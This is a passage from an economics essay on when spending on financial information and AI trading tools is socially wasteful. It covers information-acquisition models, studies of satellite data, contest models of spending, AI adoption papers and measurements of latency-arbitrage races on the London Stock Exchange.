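Which effect is larger depends partly on how much the price moves for reasons unrelated to the asset's worth, such as random changes in supply. Suppose every other quantity in the model equals 1 and traders' errors are independent. If random supply shifts have a variance of 1, solving the equations gives a response of 0.45 units for each unit of the signal, when 0.35 would be efficient. The noise effect is larger here because these shifts hide most of what the price could reveal. If the variance is only 0.01, the price is a much better guide, so traders rely on it and respond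 to their own signals by only 0.18, when 0.23 would be efficient.

An outsider can't see these errors, but Pavan and colleagues prove that the slope of the schedules shows which effect dominates. The noise effect dominates if traders buy less as the price rises, and the learning effect dominates if they buy more because they take a higher price as good news. If their orders don't depend on the price, the two effects cancel out. A market designer could look for this slope in order records, although real traders differ from one another far more than those in the model.

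The same two effects distort spending on information: the noise effect encourages traders to buy too much of it, and the learning effect encourages them to buy too little. Neither involves the loss of insurance that Hirshleifer described. Both would disappear if the market accepted only orders for a fixed quantity at whatever price emerged. But purchases would then also respond less to the asset's true worth, so this rule could leave everyone worse off overall.

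### Why a flat transaction tax fails

Pavan and colleagues show that if the quality of traders' information were fixed, a tax with three parts could correct their trading. The parts depend on the square of the quantity traded, the quantity itself and the money spent. When the noise effect dominates, the tax should be progressive, with a rate that rises with the size of the trade, so that traders respond less to their private signals. When the learning effect dominates, it should be regressive, so that they respond more.

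That tax is not enough once traders can choose how much information to buy. Except by coincidence, no tax or subsidy based only on prices and each trader's own volume makes both trading and spending on information efficient. Ignoring terms that don't affect incentives, only one such scheme corrects the trading, and it gives traders the wrong reward for being better informed. They still buy too much information if the noise effect is stronger and too little if the learning effect is stronger.

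This impossibility depends on traders sharing some of their errors, as they would if many subscribed to the same faulty data feed. If all errors were independent, the three-part tax would correct both problems. AI agents that run on the same model or buy from the same few vendors seem likely to share errors, in which case the tax could not correct both.

Pavan and colleagues find two ways to restore efficiency. If the authorities can verify what each trader spends on information, they can add a tax on that spending when the noise effect dominates, or a subsidy when the learning effect does. An agent's purchases through a platform may leave a usable record, but a firm could more easily hide research done on its own computers.

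If the authorities can't verify how much traders spend on information, they can make each trader's tax rate depend on the total volume traded in the market. Traders don't know the total when they place their orders, so better information also helps them forecast their own tax rate. By choosing how the rate varies with volume, the authorities can raise or lower the private value of information to match its social value, without disturbing trading.

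A flat tax, like the one the economist James Tobin made famous, takes the same percentage of the value of every trade. In this model its best rate is zero. The tax doesn't change how strongly traders respond to their signals or how much they gain from a better signal. It changes only how their orders respond to the price and how much they trade on average. Those were already as good as they could be, given how traders use their signals, so the tax makes them worse and leaves the problem unsolved. Government purchases meant to steer the price fail for much the same reason.

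Even the efficient schemes, which raise total welfare, may leave either the traders or the people who supply the asset worse off. Everyone in the model submits orders at the same time, so it can't be used to tell whether a flat tax would curb a race to be first. The model also assumes that nobody outside the market acts on the price. If a company's manager used the price to make decisions, that would be another reason to want traders to collect more information.

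### Measuring the value of expertise

Since theory allows for both too much information and too little, the question is what happens in actual markets. Kurlat's ratio of social to private value, which came out at 0.16 for junk-bond underwriting, is one of the few attempts at an answer. It comes from the formula

*r = η × (1 − (1 − f)/α)*.

Here α is the value expert buyers receive per dollar they spend, *f* is the share of the assets they buy that turn out to be bad, and η is the percentage by which trade in good assets grows when the experts have 1% more capital.

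Experts make mistakes, so they pay less than full value for everything they buy, and the discount deters some owners of good assets from selling. The fraction (1 − *f*)/α is the price as a share of what a good asset is worth to the buyer. One minus this fraction is society's gain, per dollar of that worth, when one more reluctant owner sells. The term η measures how readily such owners sell. Kurlat gives the inputs for two markets in the earlier version of the work.

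| | Junk bonds | Venture capital |
|---|---|---|
| Value received per dollar spent (α) | 1.046 | 1.26 |
| Share of bad assets (*f*) | 0.09 | about 0.65 |
| Response of good trades to capital (η) | 1.13 | 0.89 to 1.14 |
| Price as a share of a good asset's worth | 0.87 | about 0.28 |
| Social value divided by private value (*r*) | 0.15 | 0.64 to 0.83 |

For junk bonds, α comes from underwriters' fees, which averaged 2.76%, plus an average price rise of 1.86% on the first day of trading. The share of bad assets is the default rate among 585 bonds issued between 1987 and 1990. To estimate η, Kurlat used the collapse of the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert in February 1990. Drexel had more than 40% of the market, so its failure removed a lot of capital at once. The venture capital inputs come from other researchers' data on fund profits and how many start-ups went public or were acquired.

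The table also shows why the two ratios are so far apart. The last company to issue a junk bond gives up about 13 cents for each dollar its bond is worth, so it can't gain much from the deal, and attracting another company like it adds little. The founder of a good start-up gives up more than 70 cents. Many other founders presumably refuse such terms, and better-informed investors could offer them better ones.

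The estimate for bonds depends heavily on one bankruptcy, which happened around the time of a recession. For venture capital, Kurlat suspects that the figures for profits and failures are both too high, which would make the ratio too high as well. The formula also leaves out effects on third parties. A start-up's inventions may help other firms, and a takeover paid for with junk bonds may teach other firms better management or destroy value to save tax. So the ratio includes the benefit of experts bringing buyers and sellers together, but not the benefit of any guidance their prices give to outsiders.

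### Counting cars from space

Since 2011, investors have been able to buy counts of the cars in retailers' car parks, taken from satellite images, which indicate how busy the shops are. *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data* (Katona, Painter and colleagues, 2025) studied what happened to the shares of 44 large American retailers after a vendor began selling these counts. The data covered 67,078 shops and ran to 2017. Access cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, before the cost of processing the data, and the typical customers were hedge funds, which invest for institutions and the wealthy.

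Traders could profit from the counts. In the three days around a quarterly earnings report, retailers whose car parks had been unusually full beat the market by 1.6%, while those whose car parks had been unusually empty fell behind it by almost 3%, even after the cost of borrowing their shares. Short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply, borrowed more in the five days before a bad report, while individual investors were buying the same shares.

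Katona and colleagues compared each retailer with competitors of similar size that the satellites didn't cover, before and after coverage began. Relative to the competitors, the effective spread (twice the gap between the price of a trade and the midpoint of the market's quotes) widened by 19% of its average. The part of the spread that reflects lasting price changes after a trade grew by 29%. Both increases point to adverse selection, which was worst for smaller, younger and more volatile retailers.

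On average, prices in the days before an earnings report did not reflect more of the coming news than before until three years after coverage began. Even then, they reflected the news only a few days before the retailer announced it, so the improvement could benefit only decisions made in those few days.

This is close to the pattern we would expect if private data mainly moved money from some traders to others. Katona and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, and they decline to call their findings a one-for-one transfer from individuals to short sellers, since other professionals may have lost money too. The vendor chose which retailers to cover, so the comparison isn't a true experiment, although the two groups had followed similar paths beforehand. The method for spotting individuals' trades missed 65% of them in a later test by other researchers, but the results held up under several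 alternative methods.

The information gap may also have made it more expensive for retailers to raise money. *Is Information Risk Priced?* uses clouds, which block the satellites' view, to measure how exposed each retailer is to the gap. More exposed retailers later had higher share returns, perhaps because investors want a higher return for owning shares that other people may know more about. The higher cost of raising money would be a loss to society if it stopped a retailer from opening a worthwhile shop.

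### Better-behaved managers

Zhu (2019), in *Big Data as a Governance Mechanism*, found clearer benefits. Zhu obtained satellite images from one data company and records of online purchases from another, and compared companies that sell to consumers with related companies that don't. Once the data were on sale, the consumer companies' share returns reflected more of their future earnings, especially where professional investors had most to gain from seeking out information. Managers also traded less on inside knowledge and made better decisions about what to invest in and what to sell off.

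A retailer's managers already know how many customers they have, so they didn't need satellites to learn it. Zhu's explanation is that the data disciplines managers. When outsiders can follow a company's sales almost daily, its managers have fewer secrets to trade on, and a bad investment shows up in the share price sooner. In the model of Dow and colleagues, the benefit is different because the manager learns something new from the price.

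The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Katona and colleagues measure how much news reaches the price in the last days before an earnings report, while Zhu measures how well returns reflect future earnings in general. Prices could improve a lot over the longer period but hardly at all in those last days. Zhu's data also include online shopping, which satellite images cannot capture. The comparison groups differ too. Traders may also learn about a shop's competitors from counts of cars outside it, which would make the benefit to covered retailers look smaller when they are compared with those competitors.

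The same trades can also both widen spreads and improve prices. When a fund sells shares because the car parks are empty, it moves the price closer to the shares' true value and takes money from whoever buys them. Neither study measures the two effects in the same units. To do so, a regulator would need to know how much more the companies earned from better investment, and compare that with the resources that all the funds used up. Most of the subscription price is probably a transfer to the vendor, since one more customer doesn't require another satellite, but the analysts' time is a resource used up. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, Zhu said that at least a fifth of hedge funds managing over $1 billion have several people who only find such data and relate them to company earnings.

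Zhu doubted that publishing the car counts for everybody to use would have the same effect, because the data are enormous and messy. In separate research, Zhu and co-authors found that individual investors often ignored earnings news even when it was presented to them in a readable form, because they didn't know how to use it. An AI agent might be able to interpret such information for a small investor, in which case publication would achieve more today than when both studies collected their data.

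## Predicting how much competitors will spend

The two trading agents in the opening example could either pay $40 or stay out. Most real contestants can also choose how much to spend, and the best amount depends on what their rivals spend. The standard model of this choice, named after Gordon Tullock, treats spending as buying raffle tickets. A contestant who buys a quarter of the tickets has a one-in-four chance of winning.

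Suppose *n* equal rivals compete for a prize worth *V*. Each chooses an amount of effort, *x*, and pays *c* for each unit of it. If everyone's effort adds up to *X*, a rival's expected profit is

*V* × *x*/*X* − *c* × *x*.

One more unit of effort raises the chance of winning by (*X* − *x*)/*X*². Rivals keep adding effort until *V* times this increase has fallen to *c*. Since the rivals are equal, *X* is *n* times *x*, and solving for the money they spend gives

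spending per rival = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*²

total spending = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

Each rival wins one time in *n*, so the average profit is *V*/*n* minus the spending, or *V*/*n*². For a prize of $100, the results are:

| Rivals | Spending per rival | Total spending | Average profit per rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25.00 | $50.00 | $25.00 |
| 3 | $22.22 | $66.67 | $11.11 |
| 10 | $9.00 | $90.00 | $1.00 |
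| 50 | $1.96 | $98.00 | $0.04 |

Posner assumed that competition uses up the whole prize. Here, total spending only approaches the whole prize as the number of rivals grows.

The formulas for spending do not include the cost of effort, *c*, so lowering that cost increases effort without reducing spending. If a database query costs $1, two rivals competing for $100 make 25 queries each. If the price falls to 10 cents, they make 250 each and still spend $50 between them, but the database operator has to answer ten times as many queries.

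Joining the contest may also have an entry cost, *F*, such as the price of setting up an agent. Rivals keep joining until the average profit, *V*/*n*², falls to *F*. If *F* is $1, ten rivals enter and spend $90 on effort and $10 on entry. If *F* is $0.04, fifty enter and spend $98 on effort and $2 on entry. In both cases, they use up the whole $100.

Total spending, including entry costs, can be lower when entry is expensive, because the number of firms must be a whole number. At an entry cost of $15, two firms enter and a third stays out because it would make only $11.11 before paying to enter. The two firms spend $80 in total and keep $20. At $30, only one firm enters, needs almost no effort to win, and keeps nearly $70. If AI then cuts the entry cost from $30 to $1, total spending rises from about $30 to $100. A further cut to $0.04 attracts forty more firms but doesn't raise the total.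 Cheap agents can therefore add most to waste in markets that were previously too expensive for more than one firm to enter.

### When the fastest always wins

The fastest agent always wins a pure speed race, unlike a raffle, where someone with few tickets can still win. No fixed amount is therefore safe to spend. An agent that spends $30 loses to one that spends $31, which loses to one that spends $32. As spending nears the $100 prize, it becomes better to give up and spend nothing, but if every agent did that, a single dollar would be enough to win.

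In the stable outcome, two equal rivals each choose how much to spend at random, with every amount from $0 to $100 equally likely. Spending *b* dollars then gives a *b*% chance of winning $100, which is worth *b* dollars on average, so neither rival can do better by changing plans. On average, each spends $50 and makes no profit. Their combined spending averages $100, the full value of the prize, and adding more rivals doesn't change that average. In a single race, though, two rivals might spend almost nothing or almost $200 between them, so anyone testing this prediction needs records of many races.

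Many contests reward speed but leave some room for luck. We can represent them by making each rival's chance of winning depend on *x* raised to the power *r*, instead of on *x* itself. Total spending is then *rV*(*n* − 1)/*n*. For two rivals and a $100 prize, it is $25 when *r* is 0.5, $50 when *r* is 1 and $100 when *r* is 2. (The formula stops working when *r* is greater than *n*/(*n* − 1), because the rivals would then lose money by following it.)

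### Unequal rivals and useful prizes

Rivals spend less when one has a clear advantage. Suppose a unit of effort costs one firm $1 and the other $3.

| Average total spending for a $100 prize | Equal rivals | One rival pays three times as much for effort |
|---|---|---|
| Raffle | $50.00 | $37.50 |
| Fastest always wins | $100.00 | $33.33 |

The weaker firm has less reason to spend, so the stronger one can spend less too. Whether AI adds to the waste therefore depends on whose costs it cuts. If it cuts both firms' costs by the same percentage, total spending doesn't change. If it lets the weaker firm catch up in a speed race, total spending triples from $33.33 to $100. If it helps only the leader, spending falls, but the leader keeps more of the prize. The leader in the table's speed race already keeps about $67, so a market with little waste may still be very unequal.

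These results also apply when part of the prize is useful to society. If $60 of the winner's $100 is new value and the other $40 comes from other people, the rivals still compete for the whole $100. In the raffle, two rivals spend $50 in total, which leaves society $10 better off, while ten spend $90 in total, which leaves it $30 worse off. Even if the whole $100 were new value, rivals who can enter freely would spend $100 competing for it.

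That calculation assumes that the number of rivals doesn't affect when the information arrives. If a third rival makes it arrive earlier, the time saved has to be worth at least the $16.67 that rival adds to total spending. Some of each total may also be a transfer to data vendors rather than a resource cost.

### Why firms buy expertise that leaves them worse off

The raffle doesn't show how better information benefits a competitor. Glode, Green and Lowery explain this in *Financial Expertise as an Arms Race* (2012) with a model of two financial firms bargaining over a security. Suppose the security is equally likely to be worth $90 or $110 to the seller, and in either case is worth $8 more to the buyer, perhaps because the buyer has a customer waiting for it. The buyer names a price, and the seller accepts or refuses.

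If neither firm knows which value is right, the buyer offers $100, the seller accepts, and the buyer gets the whole $8. Now suppose the seller has analysts who identify the right value 70% of the time. After good news from them, the seller expects the security to be worth 0.7 × $110 + 0.3 × $90, or $104, and would refuse $100. The buyer has two sensible choices:

- Offer $104, which the seller accepts whatever the analysts report. The buyer gains $4.
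- Offer $96, which the seller accepts only after bad news. The buyer gains $8 half the time, or $4 on average.

The two choices are equally good for the buyer, and the model assumes the buyer picks the certain trade. The buyer pays the seller $4 more than the security is worth on average because the seller might refuse a lower price, even though the seller never acts on what the analysts find.

More expertise would backfire. If the analysts were right 80% of the time, the buyer would have to offer $106 to be sure of a trade and would gain only $2. The low offer would still gain the buyer $4 on average, so the buyer would make that offer instead. Half the trades would then fail, and the seller would gain nothing. In general, if expertise is cheap enough, firms want their analysts to be right with probability 0.5 + Δ/(*v*ₕ − *v*ₗ), where Δ is half the gain from trading and *v*ₕ − *v*ₗ is the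 difference between the two possible values. In the example, this is 0.5 + 4/20, or 70%.

When firms decide whether to hire analysts, they don't know whether they will be naming the price or responding to it. If the two roles are equally likely and the analysts cost $1 per trade, the average results are:

| Who has analysts | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | $4 | $4 |
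| Only firm A | $5 | $2 |
| Only firm B | $2 | $5 |
| Both firms | $3 | $3 |

Each firm earns $1 more by hiring analysts, whatever the other does. So both hire them, and each ends up $1 worse off than if neither had. Every trade still goes through, so the only loss so far is the cost of the analysts.

The damage grows when uncertainty suddenly increases. Suppose the security is now worth either $80 or $120 and the analysts are still right 70% of the time. The buyer would have to offer $108 to be sure of a trade, which leaves no gain. The buyer therefore offers $92, and half of the trades fail, although each would have benefited both firms. Firms may hire the analysts even when they foresee this. In a numerical example from Glode and colleagues, where uncertainty sometimes jumps by 50%, firms still choose the higher level of expertise if these jumps occur in fewer than about 15% of periods.

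Finding other uses for the analysts doesn't solve the problem, because firms have more reason to hire them if they also earn fees by advising clients. Firms may even hire so many that half of their trades fail in normal times. Similarly, a firm that buys a powerful AI system for other work might make its trading partners more wary.

Glode and colleagues assume that expertise has no social value in trading, though they point out that in practice it can help firms share risks and find the right buyer. Their model explains how sensible firms can overspend, but because of that assumption it can't be used to estimate how much of the industry's spending is waste.

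### How the benefit of better AI falls as rivals adopt it

The calculations so far held the prize fixed, but AI may change the prize as well as the cost of competing for it. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) models a market where every investor can read the same public record of past prices, payouts and economic indicators. Each investor also has a private clue about what the asset will pay. An advanced AI finds more information in the public record than a simple one.

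When investors with advanced AI trade, some of their analysis shows up in the price. Other investors can then learn from the price what they couldn't have worked out themselves, as in the theory of Grossman and Stiglitz. Upgrading is worth only what it adds to this:

value of upgrading = (1/γ) × *I*(payoff; *M* | *p*, *s*, *F*).

The term *I* measures how much the advanced analysis *M* reduces uncertainty about the payoff for an investor who already has the price *p*, a private clue *s* and a simple analysis *F*. The number γ measures the investor's aversion to risk.

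In the main numerical example, 55% of investors can upgrade from a simple AI to an advanced one. The simple AI uses only the two latest economic indicators, while the advanced AI also uses prices, payouts and indicators from the three previous trading dates. Shimao calculates what the upgrade is worth, before computing costs, to an investor too small to affect the price. When nobody else has upgraded, it is worth 0.0233 in the model's units of money. Its value falls by 56%, to 0.0102, once everyone who can upgrade has done so and all investors have retrained their AI on the new prices. Without the retraining, it would have fallen to 0.0061.

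Shimao repeated the calculation with 180 different sets of assumptions. The market settled into a usable equilibrium in 147 of them, and in all 147 the benefit fell as adoption grew. The other 33 don't show whether the benefit rises or falls. According to the equations, though, the benefit would rise if wider adoption made forecasts by simple AI worse and left those by advanced AI unchanged.

The benefit of using a larger network also fell as more of the group used one, when trained neural networks replaced the exact formulas. These markets had a small network with 200 adjustable numbers and a larger one with 4,260. Moving to the larger network was worth 0.0213 when none of the group used it, 0.0160 when half did and 0.0119 when all did, a fall of 44%. The benefit fell in all three training runs, and training the networks for longer or on new data made little difference. But three runs are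 few, and the networks' forecasts were still drifting after twelve rounds of retraining on fresh data.

On these figures, a fall in the price of AI could raise or lower spending. If the larger network cost 0.0160 per trading period, about half the group would buy it, and spending would average 0.0080 per member. If the price fell to 0.0119, everyone would buy it, and average spending would rise to 0.0119. Further price cuts would reduce spending, because everyone would already have the upgrade. Rivals in the raffle never reach that point, since they can always buy more tickets. A falling benefit therefore restrains spending much better when firms run out of better systems to buy. Shimao likewise notes that whether an arms race develops depends on computing costs and on which upgrades are available.

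Firms can also spend more in total even as each one's profit shrinks. In the raffle, as the number of rivals grows from two to ten, the average profit falls from $25 to $1, while total spending rises from $50 to $90.

### What happens to newly discovered information

Better AI can also make prices reveal less of what investors have found out for themselves. Shimao gives the example of an investor who visits a supplier and learns that orders are strong. If an AI can already infer strong sales from published reports, the visit changes the investor's forecast less, so the investor trades less on it.

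The strength of an investor's response to a private clue is β/(γ*v*), where β is how much the clue changes the forecast and *v* is the remaining uncertainty. Upgrading lowers both β and *v*. The fall in β weakens the response, but the fall in *v* strengthens it by making the investor bolder. In the main example, β falls from 0.197 to 0.125 and *v* from 0.411 to 0.328, so the response drops from 0.53 to 0.42.

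Shimao measures how precisely the price reveals private clues despite random trading. This precision falls from 2.47 to 2.26 when the group first upgrades, and to 2.07 after everyone retrains. Much of the later fall comes from retraining by investors who kept the simple AI. Precision drops to 1.99 when only they retrain, but rises slightly to 2.27 when only the upgraders do.

After the retraining, someone with simple tools learns 36% more from the price than before anyone upgraded, while someone with advanced tools learns 13% less. A small supplier might therefore plan better by watching a customer's share price, while a company with its own advanced AI would get less new information from the market. Shimao does not calculate whether society gains or loses overall, which would depend on the decisions each of them makes using the price.

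### Tests on earnings and language models

Shimao also tested part of this theory on real companies, using a simple statistical model and a more flexible one with a longer history. Each model forecast how far companies' earnings would differ from analysts' expectations, both with and without data on the company's current share price, market value and latest monthly return. Across 58,807 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, adding this market information reduced the simple model's squared error by 0.60% and the flexible model's by only 0.14%.

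This supports the idea that prices are more useful to people with weaker tools. But the effects are small, and the data don't include which investors used AI, so the test can't show whether AI adoption caused prices to reflect more analysis.

Shimao also tested how share prices responded when companies announced their earnings. Prices moved much less in response to the part of the earnings that only the flexible model had predicted than to the part it had missed. This may be because the predictable part mattered less to the companies' value. Investors could instead have traded on it already, but Shimao found no sign of prices gradually moving in the predicted direction in the weeks before the announcements.

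The last test used two language models, GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol. Both forecast earnings for 50 anonymous cases, each a real company at one point in time. Each prompt included a fictional research note that predicted either good or bad earnings, and Shimao measured how far the forecast moved when the note changed. When the models had only company accounts besides the note, the newer model's forecasts moved about 3% less than the older one's. When they also had the company's past share returns, the newer model's forecasts moved about 6% less.

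That is weak evidence that better AI makes private clues less valuable. Both models relied more on the note when they had the share returns, whereas extra public information that helps a forecast should make a private clue less useful. In a separate check, the returns didn't make a statistical forecast of the same companies' earnings more accurate. In 20 earlier cases, most of the difference between the models remained even when the returns were partly another company's. The test shows that the two models treat the same clue differently, but not that the newer one had learned more from the public record.

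### A model in which firms buy too much AI

Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, reach a gloomier conclusion. In their model, AI systems use similar data and methods, so they notice the same profitable patterns and trade on them together. The time it takes for a pattern to lose half its profit is

*h* = ln 2/(θ + δ),

where θ is how fast the pattern would fade anyway and δ is the extra speed that AI traders add. The more firms use AI, and the more similar their signals are, the larger δ becomes. Meng and Chen put this half-life at 58 months without AI and 18 months with 70% of firms using it. The 18 months is not a successful prediction, because they use that figure to calculate δ.

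Firms in this model choose for themselves whether to adopt AI. The payoff from adopting it is

trading gains − cost + γ(φ − *d*),

where φ is the share of firms that use AI and *d* is a benchmark, such as the usual share among the manager's peers. In this formula, γ is how much managers worry about their careers if they are out of step with the industry. Suppose AI would bring a firm $3 million more in trading gains than its human analysts do, at a cost of $4 million. A manager who looked only at profit would refuse it. If fitting in with the industry is worth another $2 million to the manager, the firm buys it.

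Meng and Chen derive from this that firms adopt more AI than is good for society. Their formula for the excess has one term for career worries and another for fragility, the risk that similar systems all sell at once and make a crash worse. If both were zero, the formula would give no excess. They also attribute the excess to the harm that adopters do to one another by crowding into the same trades, but the formula has no separate term for it. They only outline the proof, and the equilibrium it describes requires career worries to be strong enough.

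Meng and Chen doubt that firms can escape the crowding by looking for patterns nobody else has found, because good data sources are limited, managers feel safer using standard methods and AI systems can copy a new idea within days. These reasons are plausible, but they don't show how fast firms copy one another. Katona and colleagues found a three-year delay with satellite data, which suggests that copying can be slow, though AI may have shortened such delays since.

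The empirical part of the paper relies on simulated data. Meng and Chen built artificial portfolios with the same statistical properties as real investors' filings, then found that the portfolios became 42% more similar between 2013 and 2024. They simulated hedge fund returns and a market crash in a similar way. The simulations show that the model can produce patterns like those in real markets, but they can't show that AI caused the patterns or that firms have overspent. Meng and Chen did use actual filings for one count, in which terms related to AI became more than 50 times as common over the same period, but a firm can write about AI in a filing without wasting money on it.

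### What separates the two models

Shimao and Meng and Chen reach different conclusions, but in both models AI brings an investor smaller trading gains as more rivals use it. The models differ in what else affects the decision to buy AI.

| Assumption | Shimao | Meng and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| What better AI provides | More analysis of a public record that everyone has | Signals that share errors with other firms' AI |
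| Who decides how many firms adopt it | The researcher sets the share | Each firm chooses |
| Reasons to adopt | Trading gains only | Trading gains and managers' careers |
| Costs | Left out | The price of AI and the risk of worse crashes |
| Upgrades | One step from simple to advanced | Repeated, to keep up with rivals |

The most important of these differences is the career motive, which belongs to the manager who chooses and pays for the AI agent rather than to the agent itself. A firm would otherwise stop buying AI when the trading gains no longer covered the cost, but this motive may lead it to keep buying because everyone else is. We could look for this in real firms' accounts by checking whether they keep paying for upgrades after the extra trading profits have fallen below the price.

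Neither model describes a race to be first. In Shimao's market, all orders in a period go through together at one price, and investors can take that price into account when deciding how much to buy, so they learn from one another's analysis. In a race measured in millionths of a second, the winner trades at the old price before anyone can learn from the new one. A slow trader then can't learn from other firms' upgrades in time, and the contest in which the fastest always wins is the better model. It predicts that two evenly matched firms are enough for their spending to use up the whole prize.

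## Measuring a speed race on stock exchanges and blockchains

To test a prediction about a speed race, we need to know who lost as well as who won. Stock exchanges and blockchains are among the few places that record both. Most of the races they record are for latency arbitrage, which is profit from trading on a price that is out of date for a tiny fraction of a second.

### How a price goes out of date

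On most stock exchanges, dealers post quotes, which are offers to buy or sell a certain number of shares at a certain price. At any moment, anyone can accept a quote or the dealer can cancel it. The exchange's computer processes acceptances and cancellations one at a time, in order of arrival.

Suppose a fund that owns a basket of American shares is worth $10.00 a share. A dealer in New York offers to sell 1,000 of the fund's shares at $10.02 and to buy 1,000 at $9.98. The 4-cent gap is the dealer's spread, and the dealer earns half of it on each share traded. In Chicago, people trade futures on the same basket, which are contracts to buy or sell it later at a price fixed now. A race then goes like this:

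1. The futures price jumps by 1%, so the fund is now worth $10.10 a share.
2. Ten firms, including the dealer, see the jump at the same instant.
3. The dealer sends a message to cancel the offer at $10.02. The other nine firms each send an order to buy at $10.02.
4. All ten messages reach the exchange within a few millionths of a second, and its computer handles the first to arrive.
5. If the dealer's message is first, the offer disappears and the nine orders fail. If another firm's order is first, that firm buys 1,000 shares for 8 cents less than they are worth and makes $80. The dealer's cancellation and the other eight orders fail.

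Traders call this "sniping". If all ten firms are equally fast, the dealer escapes only one time in ten.

Nobody in this race knew anything that the dealer didn't, and the dealer was already trying to correct the wrong quote. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, contrast this with ordinary adverse selection, where a dealer loses to someone better informed. They call such profits the logical extreme of Hirshleifer's foreknowledge, because a firm can make them from news that everyone receives at exactly the same time. The sniper's win has almost no social value, since the dealer would have corrected the price in the same instant.

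### Why ordinary investors pay

Dealers have to recover their sniping losses from their other customers. Suppose every jump is 10 cents, and four ordinary investors each trade 1,000 shares with the dealer between one jump and the next. If the dealer earns *m* cents a share from investors, a snipe costs the dealer 10 − *m* cents a share. A slow dealer who loses every race breaks even, leaving other costs aside, when

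4*m* = 10 − *m*,

which gives *m* = 2 cents. The four investors then pay $80 between them, and the sniper takes the $80.

A fast dealer escapes one snipe in ten, so it loses $72 on average and keeps $8. Each of the nine snipers has a one-in-ten chance of winning $80, also worth $8. The firms therefore do equally well as dealers or snipers. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) shows that, in general, the spread at which a slow dealer breaks even also leaves fast firms indifferent between the two roles.

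If each of the ten firms spends its $8 on speed, the race uses up the whole $80, which came from the investors. Faster equipment doesn't help those investors, because when all ten firms upgrade together, the dealer still escapes one time in ten and still has to charge 2 cents.

Sniping also makes it harder to trade large amounts. A dealer who offers 2,000 shares instead of 1,000 doubles the possible loss from one snipe, from $80 to $160, but doesn't double the income, because few investors want that many shares. Dealers therefore offer fewer shares, and a pension fund that wants to sell a large holding gets a worse price.

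### Faster traders, unchanged profits

Budish and colleagues studied a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York, both of which follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Their prices move almost perfectly together over a day, an hour or even a minute, but not over much shorter periods. In 2011, the typical correlation between their price changes was about 0.1 over 10 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) and below 0.01 over one millisecond, where 1 means moving perfectly together and 0 means no relation. On the afternoon of 9 August 2011, for example, the futures price jumped by about 2.5 index points before the fund's price moved, so whoever acted first could buy the fund and sell the futures.

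The median opportunity of this sort lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 but only 7 milliseconds by 2011. Yet the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded throughout those years, before subtracting the cost of the equipment needed to capture it. The number of opportunities rose and fell mainly with overall market volatility.

The firms had to be faster to earn the same profit from each opportunity, whereas we would expect that profit to shrink if competition were removing a flaw in the market. Budish and colleagues conclude that the available profit is more like a constant produced by the way exchanges handle orders, and they estimate it at about $75 million a year for this one pair of products. One pair can't show that profits held steady everywhere, but it is a good test because so many firms were competing for it.

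Firms spent heavily to save those milliseconds. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a cable between Chicago and New York that ran in a nearly straight line instead of following railways and going around mountains. It cost an estimated $300 million and cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Within three years it was obsolete, because microwave links had cut the trip to 8.5. Light takes about 8 milliseconds to go there and back, so only about half a millisecond was left to save on that route.

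The race then moved elsewhere, so a regulator who measured only the time between Chicago and New York would have mistakenly thought it was nearly over. Aquilina and colleagues describe firms building trading programs into hardware, renting space beside exchanges' computers and on the exchanges' rooftops, and hiring highly skilled staff. In 2021 the press reported plans for satellite links between markets on different continents.

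### Finding races by their losers

Ordinary market data show each quote, cancellation and trade, but leave out attempts that failed. In the example, they would show one firm buying 1,000 shares at $10.02, but not the other nine firms' failed attempts. Researchers had therefore measured particular trades they already knew about, or counted price differences without knowing whether anyone could have profited from them.

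Aquilina and colleagues obtained the missing messages through Britain's financial regulator, which used its legal powers to request them from the London Stock Exchange. The roughly 2.2 billion messages covered the 350 largest companies on 43 trading days between August and October 2015. The exchange had replied to each failed attempt, for example with a notice that a cancellation had come too late. A single clock had recorded the time of every message at the outer edge of the exchange's system, the point after which the sender's speed no longer matters.

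Messages had to meet four conditions to count as a race:

- At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market.
- At least one of them tried to trade against a quote. The others could be trying to do the same or to cancel the quote.
- At least one attempt succeeded and at least one failed.
- The attempts came so close together that nobody could have been reacting to the first one.

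The last condition depends on how fast participants can react. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second) to process a message, and the fastest traders needed at least 29 more to respond to the result. A message that arrived less than 179 microseconds after another was too early to be a reply to it, so both senders were probably responding to the same news. This window lengthened when the exchange was slow, so Aquilina and colleagues capped it at 500 microseconds to reduce the chance that the later sender had seen something new.

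| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per share per day, 100 largest companies | 537, about one a minute |
| Most common gap between winner and first loser | 5 to 10 microseconds |
| Share of trading in those companies that took place in races | about 22% by value |
| Share of wins and of losses by the six most successful firms | over 80% of each |
| Average prize | about £2 |
| Race profits compared with all other trading | 0.53 basis points |

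The gaps were so small that in about 4% of races the winning message had reached the exchange slightly after a losing one, and won only because it passed through the exchange's system faster. A day's races in a typical large company's shares lasted 0.043 seconds in total.

Most contestants were snipers. An average race had about three participants, and a firm trading against the quote won roughly 90% of the time. The six leading firms did about 80% of the buying and selling against quotes in races but posted only 42% of the quotes taken in them, so on balance money flowed from other dealers to these six. In about a fifth of races, though, the winner had lost money on the trade one second later.

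A basis point is a hundredth of one percent, so 0.53 basis points comes to 53 cents on a $10,000 trade. A household saving for retirement can ignore that, but the $530,000 a year it comes to for a fund that trades $10 billion is harder to ignore. The average effective spread in the data was just over 3 basis points. Aquilina and colleagues divide 0.53 by this spread and estimate that ending latency arbitrage, for example through batch auctions, would cut the cost of trading by 17%. The estimate assumes that competition would make dealers pass on their savings.

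The results also depend on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. With a window of 3 milliseconds, races make up 44% of trading in the largest companies, but a longer window also includes more traders who were reacting to one another. The main estimate counts separate trading desks at one firm as rivals, which overstates the amount of racing if those desks don't compete.

### What the $5 billion measures

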